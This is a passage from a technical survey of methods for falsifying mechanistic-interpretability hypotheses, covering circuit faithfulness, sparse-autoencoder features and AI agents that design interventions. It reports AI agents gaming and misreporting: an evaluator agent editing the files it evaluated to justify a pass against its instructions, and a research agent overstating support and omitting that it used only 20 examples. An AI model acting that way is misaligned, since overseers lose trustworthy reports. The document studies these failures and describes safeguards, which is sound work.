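where $M(x)$ is the model's output on the sentence $x$, and $C(x,\tilde{x})$ is the circuit's output when the patch input is $\tilde{x}$. The divergence is zero if the two assign the same probabilities to every token. If the model is nearly certain of a word, a divergence of 7 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about $e^{-7}$, or one in 1,100.

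The original circuit studies used patch inputs that differed less from the input being patched. In the indirect-object task, only the names changed, while the object and place stayed the same. The main experiment allowed any patch input because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the object or place. A further million pairs per task used matched patch inputs, as in the original studies.

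| Circuit | Any patch: mean | Any patch: maximum | Matched patch: mean | Matched patch: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With matched patches, the indirect-object circuit seems to match the model well on average, and only 1% of pairs exceed 2.49. But in one of the worst pairs, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 small's top answer is "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. This refutes the claim that the circuit behaves like the model on every such sentence, but not Wang and colleagues' claim about the average.

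The values for unmatched patches need more caution because some don't fit the outputs listed beside them. In one pair, the circuit and the model both rank "Erica" first, yet the reported divergence is 13.35. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked token always has a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that token, the divergence should not be much above 10.8. The matched results that IOI researchers would consider closest to the original test do not show this problem.

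Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the unmatched results by object and found that the indirect-object circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a sentence involves something romantic. However, the dataset has only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball. A searcher able to write new sentences could test the idea on sentences about a love letter or a football.

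The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even on its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top answer matched the model's. These pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, which leaves few correct answers, with a patch year ending in 01, for which almost any answer is correct. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs had the same patch input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answered "file" even though the function it was completing had no such parameter.

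Random sampling can show how common large failures are. About 1,000 independent samples can put a fairly reliable upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence, though not on the maximum. Sampling also can't find failures outside the templates it draws from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the model throughout a continuous region around chosen inputs. Such proofs suit small numerical changes, such as slightly altered pixels, better than changes of wording.

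### Looking where the model makes mistakes

A searcher can also focus on inputs that the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce these errors. They tested four circuits for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task: the 26-head circuit and three that automated methods found. With mean ablation, the circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

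Some of this gap could arise because the model's errors often have narrow margins, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the result. But a gap remained on this task when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. They then searched for heads that the 26-head circuit had left out, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The errors had therefore revealed real omissions, though repairing them made the circuit considerably larger.

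A failure on one input is less useful for comparing two circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a poor circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, and adding correct connections can then make it worse on that input. Averages can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the worse one sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. When the score misranked two alternative circuits on the greater-than task with zero ablation, the higher-scoring one performed about 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

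### Changing a text to raise a number

Much of the work on optimizing inputs concerns features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To interpret a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text and look at the passages that activate the feature most. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) note in *ADAPT* that this method can't separate properties that always occur together in the collection. Researchers can separate them by building a text specifically to activate the feature.

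Text is made of discrete tokens, so an optimizer can't adjust it by tiny amounts as it could with the pixels of an image. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on attacking language models, works around this as follows:

1. It starts with a random prompt and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the activation.
2. It makes a batch of new prompts, each with one of the promising replacements.
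3. It runs the model on all of them, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

The estimates can be wrong, which is why the method tests each candidate on the model. The prompts it finds can also be gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG with an evolutionary method that maintains a population of prompts. It scores a prompt $t$ by

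$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation and $S(t)$ is how surprising the model finds each token on average. Different members of the population use different values of $\lambda$, so the search returns both fluent prompts with moderate activation and strange ones with high activation.

These searches often get stuck. Cardoso and colleagues found that runs for the same feature could reach very different activations depending on the starting prompt. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then replaces tokens, keeping the groups separate so that variants of one prompt don't replace all the others. On SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, ADAPT consistently outperformed GCG, the evolutionary method and a simpler tree search. A run took about 80 seconds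 on one graphics processor.

Optimization works well when a number measures how badly an input violates the hypothesis. For instance, a searcher could edit a sentence to increase the divergence between a circuit and the full model, instead of sampling random pairs until one diverges widely. But if the hypothesis is "this feature is active only on reasoning", a counterexample must have high activation and contain no reasoning, and activation alone measures only the first. An optimizer may therefore produce a text that contains reasoning. If it produces gibberish, the hypothesis may not cover it.

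*ContextBench* (2025) notes that a language model rewriting prompts without gradients produces fluent text but can't directly target a chosen activation. One extension of the evolutionary method combines the two approaches by having a language model periodically write variations of the current prompts, which are then added to the population.

### Attacking supposed reasoning features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can be more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text simply because it detects a phrase such as "wait" or "let me", which is more common in reasoning text. Other researchers had used this difference in activity to label SAE features as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) challenged such labels by using a language model's ability to follow instructions such as "keep the reasoning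 but change the wording".

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not become active just because a text without reasoning contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the wording or style.

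They compared reasoning texts from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, with ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between the reasoning and web texts, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). These features already met the first criterion, at least on average.

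The researchers next tested token injection. They identified the tokens that most activated each feature, then inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting three tokens at the start and inserting common two- or three-token sequences. A feature counted as responsive if the best method raised its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations and the increase was statistically significant.

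In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded. Including three additional models and two other ways of selecting candidates widens the range to 43% to 96%. Many effects were much larger than the low threshold of 0.2. In one configuration, injection raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 on reasoning text, so a few large activations account for much of the apparent match.

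### The falsification loop

Features that didn't respond to injected tokens might track something more abstract. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the searcher:

1. Gemini sees the feature's top tokens and several reasoning passages that strongly activate it, and proposes a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but supposedly no reasoning. It also paraphrases five of the reasoning passages to keep their meaning while avoiding the pattern.
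3. The model under study processes these texts. Let $\tau$ be half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A non-reasoning text counts as a false positive if its peak activation exceeds $\tau$. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its peak stays below $0.1\tau$, or 5% of the original maximum.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early once there are at least three false positives and three false negatives.
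5. Gemini reviews the evidence and classifies the feature as genuine or as a confound, meaning that it tracks something that merely accompanies reasoning.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features tested in the three additional models. Among the 153 features with search statistics, 75% took at most two rounds, and three reached the ten-round limit.

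One feature seemed to detect the phrase "First, I need to". It was active on a text about coring an apple that contained the phrase. Token injection missed this feature because it inserted sequences of at most three tokens, and the feature responded to a longer phrase. Another feature was active on a passage that worked out how many stickers Jane had left after giving some away. It stopped activating when Gemini rewrote the passage without the first-person planning but kept the subtraction.

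### Could a genuine feature have passed?

The result of zero out of 248 is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues report no positive control, a feature with a known meaning that the loop should accept. For example, they could have had Gemini write English texts to activate a feature known to detect French, and French paraphrases to suppress it. If the loop had rejected the French label too, its rejection of the reasoning labels would mean much less.

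The stopping rule is demanding enough that a useful but imperfect reasoning feature would probably trigger it. Suppose a feature responds correctly to 90% of Gemini's texts of each kind, and the results are independent. Over ten rounds, with a total of 50 texts of each kind, there is about a 79% chance of finding at least three false positives and three false negatives, which is enough to end the search.

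The speed of the searches suggests that the features were much less reliable than this. For the same 90%-correct feature, a search would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding three failures of each kind within two rounds, but three-quarters of the searches finished that quickly. Strictness alone can't explain the result, provided that Gemini's texts were what they were supposed to be.

Using the same model for every step is a problem here. The model under study produces the activations, so Gemini can't fake them, but Gemini decides what counts as non-reasoning text and whether a paraphrase preserves the reasoning, and then judges the evidence from its own attacks. If its idea of reasoning is too narrow, the same mistake will affect both the counterexamples and the classification. A feature also doesn't have to reach a fixed numerical score to be called genuine.

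Some of the published counterexamples are debatable. One text presented as non-reasoning describes assembling a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. Many people would call that practical reasoning. For another feature, a supposed paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection, while the original passages planned how to answer a question, so the feature may be right not to activate on it. Human raters who didn't know the activations could check both kinds of text to see how many counterexamples are valid.

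Another option is to fix the texts in advance. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses one set of passages that keep a reasoning relation but remove its usual cue words, and another that keep the cue words in ordinary content. Every method it compares receives the same passages, and the features and activation thresholds are also fixed beforehand. Success rates can therefore be compared across features, but a searcher that can adapt its texts to each feature is more likely to find an unusual weakness.

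Even a fair test would cover only individual features that researchers had selected for their contrast with web text. Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why such features might favour verbal cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random component spread over $k-1$ other directions, representing the many ways to express the reasoning. An SAE with a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the contribution from each direction by $\lambda/2$ and discards anything smaller than that.

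For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k - 1 = 2{,}500$. The cue has size 1, and the SAE keeps 0.9 of it. The rest of the reasoning has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{2{,}500} = 0.02$ in each direction, far below the cutoff of 0.1, so the SAE discards almost all of it. The example assumes that the variation is spread evenly over known directions, which may not be true in a real model. But it shows how a model could represent reasoning across many directions without any single SAE feature tracking it. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

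Their evidence is therefore strongest against calling a feature a reasoning feature because it is more active on reasoning text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) supports this criticism with a different method. It found SAE features that separated good from bad reasoning, but the separation mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. About 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

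Changing the features directly gives less clear results. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their top candidates and reported minimal changes or declines on two benchmarks. Some declines were large. In one case, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Amplifying a feature that strongly could disrupt the model in many ways, so the drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also found that suppressing supposed reasoning features damaged the model's formal output, which suggests that reasoning and formatting may be hard to separate in these features.

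### Competing explanations of the same feature

Refuting one label doesn't establish the alternative that Gemini proposes. InterpAgent, built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, instead compares several explanations of a feature. For each explanation, a language model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not. The system runs the prompts through the model under study and ranks the explanations on seven measures. Two compare the activations on the two sets of prompts. The others include how well a language model can use the explanation to pick out the activating prompts, and how coherent it judges the explanation to be.

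The agent then looks at where an explanation did worst and revises it. It can stop when the same explanation keeps ranking first, further revisions barely improve the ranking, and new control prompts reveal no more counterexamples. If two different explanations do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared an initial explanation with up to four revisions for each feature. They report how often any of the revisions ranked first:

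| Language model writing the explanations | Features | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

They take these results as evidence that revision improves explanations. But the initial explanation is only one of five candidates, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's is too close to 80% to show an improvement with only 60 features. GPT-4o mini's initial explanations ranked first more often than the 20% expected by chance. A fairer test would compare only the initial and final explanations, on new prompts.

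Individual cases are more persuasive, though the measurements are noisy. The initial explanation of one feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responded to informal French. The best revision included the French, and its predicted prompts activated the feature much more than the controls did (*d* = 2.53). Another revision scored −0.72, meaning its controls activated the feature more. The two revisions are worded almost identically, so the difference probably comes largely from the prompts the language model happened to write.

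In a small model trained on Python code, InterpAgent's search for features found two of the four important neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. It then wrote and tested explanations for 14 neurons in that model, and the explanations' predictions were correct 75% of the time on average. Refining an explanation with GPT-4o mini took about three minutes and cost $0.006 per feature, so repeating the test with several independent sets of prompts would be affordable.

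## How AI agents design interventions that refute a hypothesis

An agent that only writes input texts can't find flaws that appear only when someone replaces an activation, like those in the True-or-False network. To find these, an agent has to choose which component's activation to replace, what to replace it with, and which result would count against the hypothesis. Khan et al. and Haklay et al. built agents that do this for the components of a circuit, one at a time.

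### From a claim to a verdict

Khan and colleagues built HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), a system that takes a language model through a fixed series of steps. Their running example is a two-layer transformer that reads letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". On "c x a" it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Two components, the layer-0 MLP and head 1.2, compute this fraction. HyVE receives the names of these components and a few inputs with their outputs, and has to work out what each component does.

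With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the test of the MLP went as follows:

1. The agent recorded the MLP's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while the outputs for the other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
2. It proposed that the MLP detects whether a letter is "x" and writes the answer in the same way at every position.
3. It derived a prediction. If an "x" receives the MLP output of another letter, the rest of the network should stop counting it as an "x", and the reverse swap should make another letter count as one.
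4. It wrote and ran code for both swaps. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete shift.
5. It decided that the results supported the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, giving the "x" in "c x a" the MLP output of a "c" should change the three outputs to 0, 0 and 0, and giving the "c" the MLP output of an "x" should change them to 1, 1 and 2/3. If the agent had only set the MLP's output to zero, it would have learned that the network needs the MLP, but not what the network uses it for.

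The agent did less well with head 1.2, which averages the MLP's signals over all the letters so far. It described this correctly but added that the head attends more to "x" than to other letters, when the head actually attends to all of them equally. The agent tested its description by replacing the head's output with an average value and checking whether the running fraction became less accurate. That should happen whether or not the head attends more to "x", so the test could not expose the mistake.

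A better test would target the disputed detail. The agent could overwrite the attention weights with equal ones. If the head gives each "x" twice the weight of any other letter, the weighted average it outputs at the end of "c x a" should fall from 2/4 to 1/3. If its weights were already equal, the output should stay the same.

An agent is more likely to think of a test that could refute a hypothesis if it has a rival explanation in mind. Haklay and colleagues instruct their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, to list several hypotheses whenever it receives new results and to design experiments that distinguish them. In one run, it studied head 9.9, a name mover in the indirect-object circuit. Its hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever is not performing the action, whatever the verb, and that it simply attends to names early in the text. To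 distinguish these, the agent replaced "gave" with verbs such as "talked to", swapped the order of the names, and added a third person.

The agent's final account still contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the head's output gives the recipient's name a probability near 1, as measured by the logit lens, a method that converts an activation directly into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The second is that the head carries structural information and not the identity of the name, which the agent concluded because patching did not transfer specific names. The agent stopped there, though another reader might have asked for one more experiment.

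### Plans, code and the value of testing

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small circuits with 163 annotated components, to measure how well HyVE works. The networks derive from programs that a compiler turned into transformers, so the researchers could read each component's role off the program. They left out two versions of the indirect-object task because language models may have memorized the published circuit.

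HyVE labels each component with one of five broad roles, describes it in a sentence, and identifies the task the whole circuit performs. The description score ranges from 0 to 1, and the test-plan score from 0 to 2.

| Language model | Correct role labels | Description score | Correct task | Correct task without validation | Code runs without error | Test-plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
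| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role-label scores make the systems look better than they are. An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time, and the systems score much lower on descriptions than on labels.

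GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude wrote the most reliable code but often planned tests that missed part of the hypothesis. The plan scores cover only 17 components, and the two human raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though two language models that scored all the plans ranked the four systems in the same order.

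Common coding errors included arrays of the wrong shape and positions that were off by one because every sequence starts with a special marker. An error that stops the program is easy to notice, but if the agent patches the wrong position and the program still runs, the swap may have no effect, and the agent could mistake that for a refutation. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but better code will not help if the plan tests the wrong thing.

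HyVE can try up to three hypotheses per component and run code up to five times per stage. If none of the hypotheses is supported, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. Some of its final explanations have therefore failed their test or never had a working test.

Removing the validation stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance, since its score varied by about 4 points between repeated runs on part of the benchmark. Validation made a modest difference partly because the first hypothesis was often good enough. Khan and colleagues stress that even a correct guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism.

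In a comparison on 31 tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. It had the same language model and information as HyVE, but no prescribed steps. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that an agent tested anything, so anyone who asks an agent to attack a hypothesis needs to see which interventions it ran.

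HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models, so expense is unlikely to be the obstacle for circuits of this size.

### A refuted hypothesis about arithmetic

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model that Meta trained on ordinary text. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Earlier researchers had located it but had not assigned a role to each component, so the agents had no published roles to remember. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components using 99 sums that the model answers correctly. They deliberately included four components that seem relevant but make almost no difference when removed.

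Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong, although it had been the best at identifying tasks on the small circuits. Gemini often wrongly treated a sign of the answer in a component's output as proof that the component mattered. For example, the last MLP has the strongest answer signal under the logit lens of the MLPs tested, but setting its output to zero only lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 99%.

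Claude's work on head 16.1 shows an intervention refuting a plausible claim. The agent saw that the head attends mostly to the third number and proposed that it is a main route for carrying that number to the end of the prompt. If so, removing the head should cause many errors. The agent removed it, and accuracy did not fall. It then proposed that the head is a backup, which should matter only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are gone. This time the prediction held. The interventions that Khan and colleagues ran to establish the reference roles show the same pattern:

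| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.31 | 98.0% |
| 15.3 | 74.7% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12.1% |

Removing head 16.1 alone refutes the claim that the model depends on it for the third number, but not the weaker, true claim that the head carries that number. If a person had published the hypothesis that the head "moves the third number to the end", the agent would first have needed to find out which claim the person meant.

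### Disagreeing with published analyses

The agent itself had made the refuted claim about head 16.1. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's conclusions with what people had published about six circuits, which have 143 components in total. The agent received the list of components and 20 prompts for each task, but not the published descriptions. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. Another language model then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

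The agent agreed with the published accounts about as often as a simpler system in which the same language model read one fixed batch of results and answered immediately. Designing its own experiments therefore did not consistently improve the agent's score. But agreement with published work is a poor way to score an agent that looks for counterexamples, because the agent loses points when it correctly rejects a published description.

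Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M had been labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show the attention pattern that the label implies. So Haklay and colleagues checked the label on general text, where it held in only 42% of cases.

This is close to the proposal, because people made a claim, an agent's experiments cast doubt on it, and people then checked the doubt with a simple count on new text. The main difference is that the agent was trying to describe the head and did not know it was testing an existing claim. The researchers found the conflict only when they compared its description with the published label. A searcher given the label and its intended scope could have focused on the indirect-object sentences, where a failure would have done more damage to the original claim.

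Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in a group of 40 heads in LLaMA-7B. The task gives the contents of several boxes and then asks for one of them, as in "Box F contains the". The published account says that these heads fetch the right object. The researchers turned this label into three predictions and checked every head on 500 examples:

- The head should attend most to the right object.
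- Its output should not favour a wrong object.
- Replacing its activation with one from another prompt should not make the right answer more likely.

Some of the heads did not behave as predicted. Labeling a group implies that the label fits every member, so an agent can look for the member it fits worst.

The claim that two heads do the same job also suggests an intervention, which is to swap their weights and see whether the model's predictions change. Haklay and colleagues swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from the weights that determine what it writes (OV). They define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

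$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the probabilities of the next token. Interchangeable heads have a distance near zero.

They used these distances to compute a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. On five tasks, the groups people published scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups are better than chance, though the heads in some of them fit together only loosely. A damaging swap does not by itself refute a shared role, because two heads in different layers could do the same job with signals in different formats.

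Another difficulty with published circuits is that the agent may already know the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the groups of heads by layer and number. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis.

To test whether the agent relied on prior knowledge, the researchers mixed scrambled values into its experimental results. Its performance barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence. At lower noise levels, it may have relied on memory or detected the pattern despite the noise.

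### Separating the author from the tester

In both systems, the same model writes and tests the hypothesis, so it can miss the same possibility at both steps, as HyVE did with head 1.2. Using a separate tester avoids this only if the tester bases its conclusions on the evidence.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) includes ten projects in which people gave a research agent a hypothesis from an established paper, and the agent had to design and run experiments to test it. In the indirect-object project, the agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The published circuit keeps 87%. The agent's result suggests that either the hypothesis or the experiment was wrong, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect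 that the agent was repeating what it remembered from its training data.

A separate evaluator, MechEvalAgent, caught the contradiction. It reads the plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and tests the findings on new data and models. In another project, it found that removing a supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. The human evaluator had said only that the conclusion lacked justification.

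Across 30 projects, including ten by human researchers, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that the experts did not. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, compared with about 45% on average for versions that could not run code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and one was assigned to each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any one run. This rule finds more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

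*Mechanist* uses separate agents to write hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and decide on revisions. The verification agent checks that the reported results come from completed experiments. It then tests whether conclusions that seem supported also hold with other methods, datasets or models. These tests can overturn a false conclusion, but the agent does not look for the case most likely to refute it. In the paper's case studies, all four agents use Claude Opus 4.7, so they may miss the same errors, although GPT-5.4 provides an independent review before any revision.

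One of these studies shows how to make an ablation test demanding. The hypothesis was that particular heads help a model report what another person believes, even when the belief is false. To count as responsible, the heads had to meet several numerical conditions:

- Removing them lowers accuracy on the belief questions by at least 30 percentage points, and by clearly more than removing random heads does.
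- Accuracy on related tasks falls by at most 10 points.
- The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises by at most 5%.

In Pythia-1B, removing head 4.1 lowered accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34%, while perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. The last two conditions guard against an ablation that damages the whole model, but they only partly address whether the intervention leaves the model in a meaningful state.

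The benchmark in *Mechanist* is closer to the proposal than *Mechanist*'s verification stage is. Each system received only the main claim from one of 16 published papers and had to design experiments to test it. Human experts gave *Mechanist* 83.3% for experimental design and 92.2% for execution, roughly 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code's scores. Claude Code sometimes replaced the required method, so it may have tested a different claim. However, scores also depend on whether the conclusion agrees with the original paper or plausibly explains the difference, so a system that confirms a false published claim could score well.

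When one agent writes a claim and another tests it, they have to agree in advance on what would refute it. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, one agent records a hypothesized mechanism and the observation that would refute it before another agent designs the attack. A third agent then compares the outcome with that record and classifies the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. The advance record prevents an agent from inventing an explanation to fit the outcome.

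The "inconclusive" option matters more when the hypothesis comes from a person. Khan and colleagues tell HyVE to prefer "refute" when a result is ambiguous. This is sensible for an agent that can write another hypothesis, but an agent searching for counterexamples to a person's hypothesis would report many false ones if it followed the same rule.

Other projects partly separate proposing a claim from testing it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions of features, and each tests the other's by using them to predict when the features are active. *AutoMechInterp*, an open-source benchmark, evaluates claims produced elsewhere by applying fixed rules to their evidence, so the same evidence always gets the same verdict.

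None of these systems gives an agent a fixed human hypothesis and rewards it only for finding an intervention that refutes that hypothesis. Their results also don't measure how many more errors a separate tester finds than the author of a claim would. A separate tester can also tamper with the work it is testing. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files it was evaluating to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change. An agent rewarded for refutations would have an incentive to justify a failure instead, so it should not be able to alter the network, the hypothesis or the code that measures the result.

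## Whether a counterexample counts, and what happens to the hypothesis

Keeping the agent away from the measuring code prevents tampering, but a searcher can also report a false counterexample by mistake. Before anyone changes the hypothesis, a person or a second AI system needs to confirm five things:

- The result reproduces.
- The input and the intervention lie within the stated scope.
- The code did what the searcher intended.
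- The deviation exceeds the tolerance.
- The intervention did not put the network into a state that it never enters on its own.

### Repeating the run and reading the code

A network gives practically the same output every time for the same input, so a single failed run is easy to repeat. Choices the searcher did not record cause more trouble. Bai and colleagues describe a research agent that studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as the score of its circuit. When their evaluation system, MechEvalAgent, repeated the experiment, it got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so.

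A counterexample's intervention, as well as its input, must fall within the hypothesis's scope. Suppose a hypothesis about the indirect-object circuit covers only swaps between sentences that differ only in their names. A swap that also changes the object from a necklace to a basketball does not refute it, even if both sentences come from the right templates. If the wording of the hypothesis leaves this open, its author will be tempted to choose the reading that survives, so it is safer to ask someone who has not seen the result which reading applies.

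Mistakes in the code are harder to spot because the description of an experiment can be correct even when the experiment itself is wrong. In *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) report that research agents know words such as "ablation" and "patching" but often don't know the procedures behind them. Some agents claimed to have validated a result causally when their checks were not causal.

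Two control runs catch many errors in code that swaps activations. In the first, the experimenter replaces an activation with itself, which should leave the output unchanged. In the second, they copy in another input's whole residual stream at the last token, after the final layer. The output should match the other input's output exactly. If the code is off by one position, the output will not change.

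When a hypothesis is about every case, a counterexample passes the tolerance check if its error exceeds the tolerance. The failures a searcher finds can't settle a claim about an average, so someone has to draw a fresh sample to test it.

### States the network never enters

In an extreme example from Redwood Research, a tester replaces a component's activation with an enormous number. This would wreck the behaviour of almost any real model, so it would refute the claim that the network never uses the activation. It would not refute what researchers usually mean when they say that a component doesn't matter.

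Less extreme interventions can cause the same problem, because each activation may be normal even when the combination is not. In a toy network, the tester can look for an ordinary input that produces the same combination. One of the earlier counterexamples in the True-or-False network passes this test. In that version of the network, C is on when the third number is above 5, and A is on when the first number is above 3 or the third is above 5, but not both. The tester ran (8, 0, 4) with C taken from (8, 0, 7), which left A on, B off and C on. The input (2, 0, 7) produces the same three values without any intervention, because its third number turns on both A and C. In a language model, the tester won't find an exact match and can only check whether the altered activations look unusual compared with those on a large sample of text.

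A complete ban on unusual states would be too strict, though. In a comment on the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Lucius Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals. Its first half turns the request into 50 numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. Someone might find a pattern in the second half that occurs only for giraffes and conclude that this half uses the concept "giraffe". If an experimenter sets the 50 numbers to describe a unicorn, the network draws one, even though its training data contained no unicorns.

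Although no ordinary request produces that state, the experiment is good evidence against the idea that the network's second half looks up known animals. A lookup would have no entry for a unicorn, and a broken network would be unlikely to draw a good one by accident. An unusual state is most misleading when the only evidence is that the behaviour got worse, since almost any damage can make it worse.

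### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can also produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this happens when an experimenter swaps only one direction of the activations between two inputs.

A simple example is a network with three hidden units that should output whatever number it receives. Unit 1 holds the number but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 connects to the output with a weight of 2, but it is zero on every input. Unit 3 holds the number and passes it to the output, so the real mechanism uses only unit 3.

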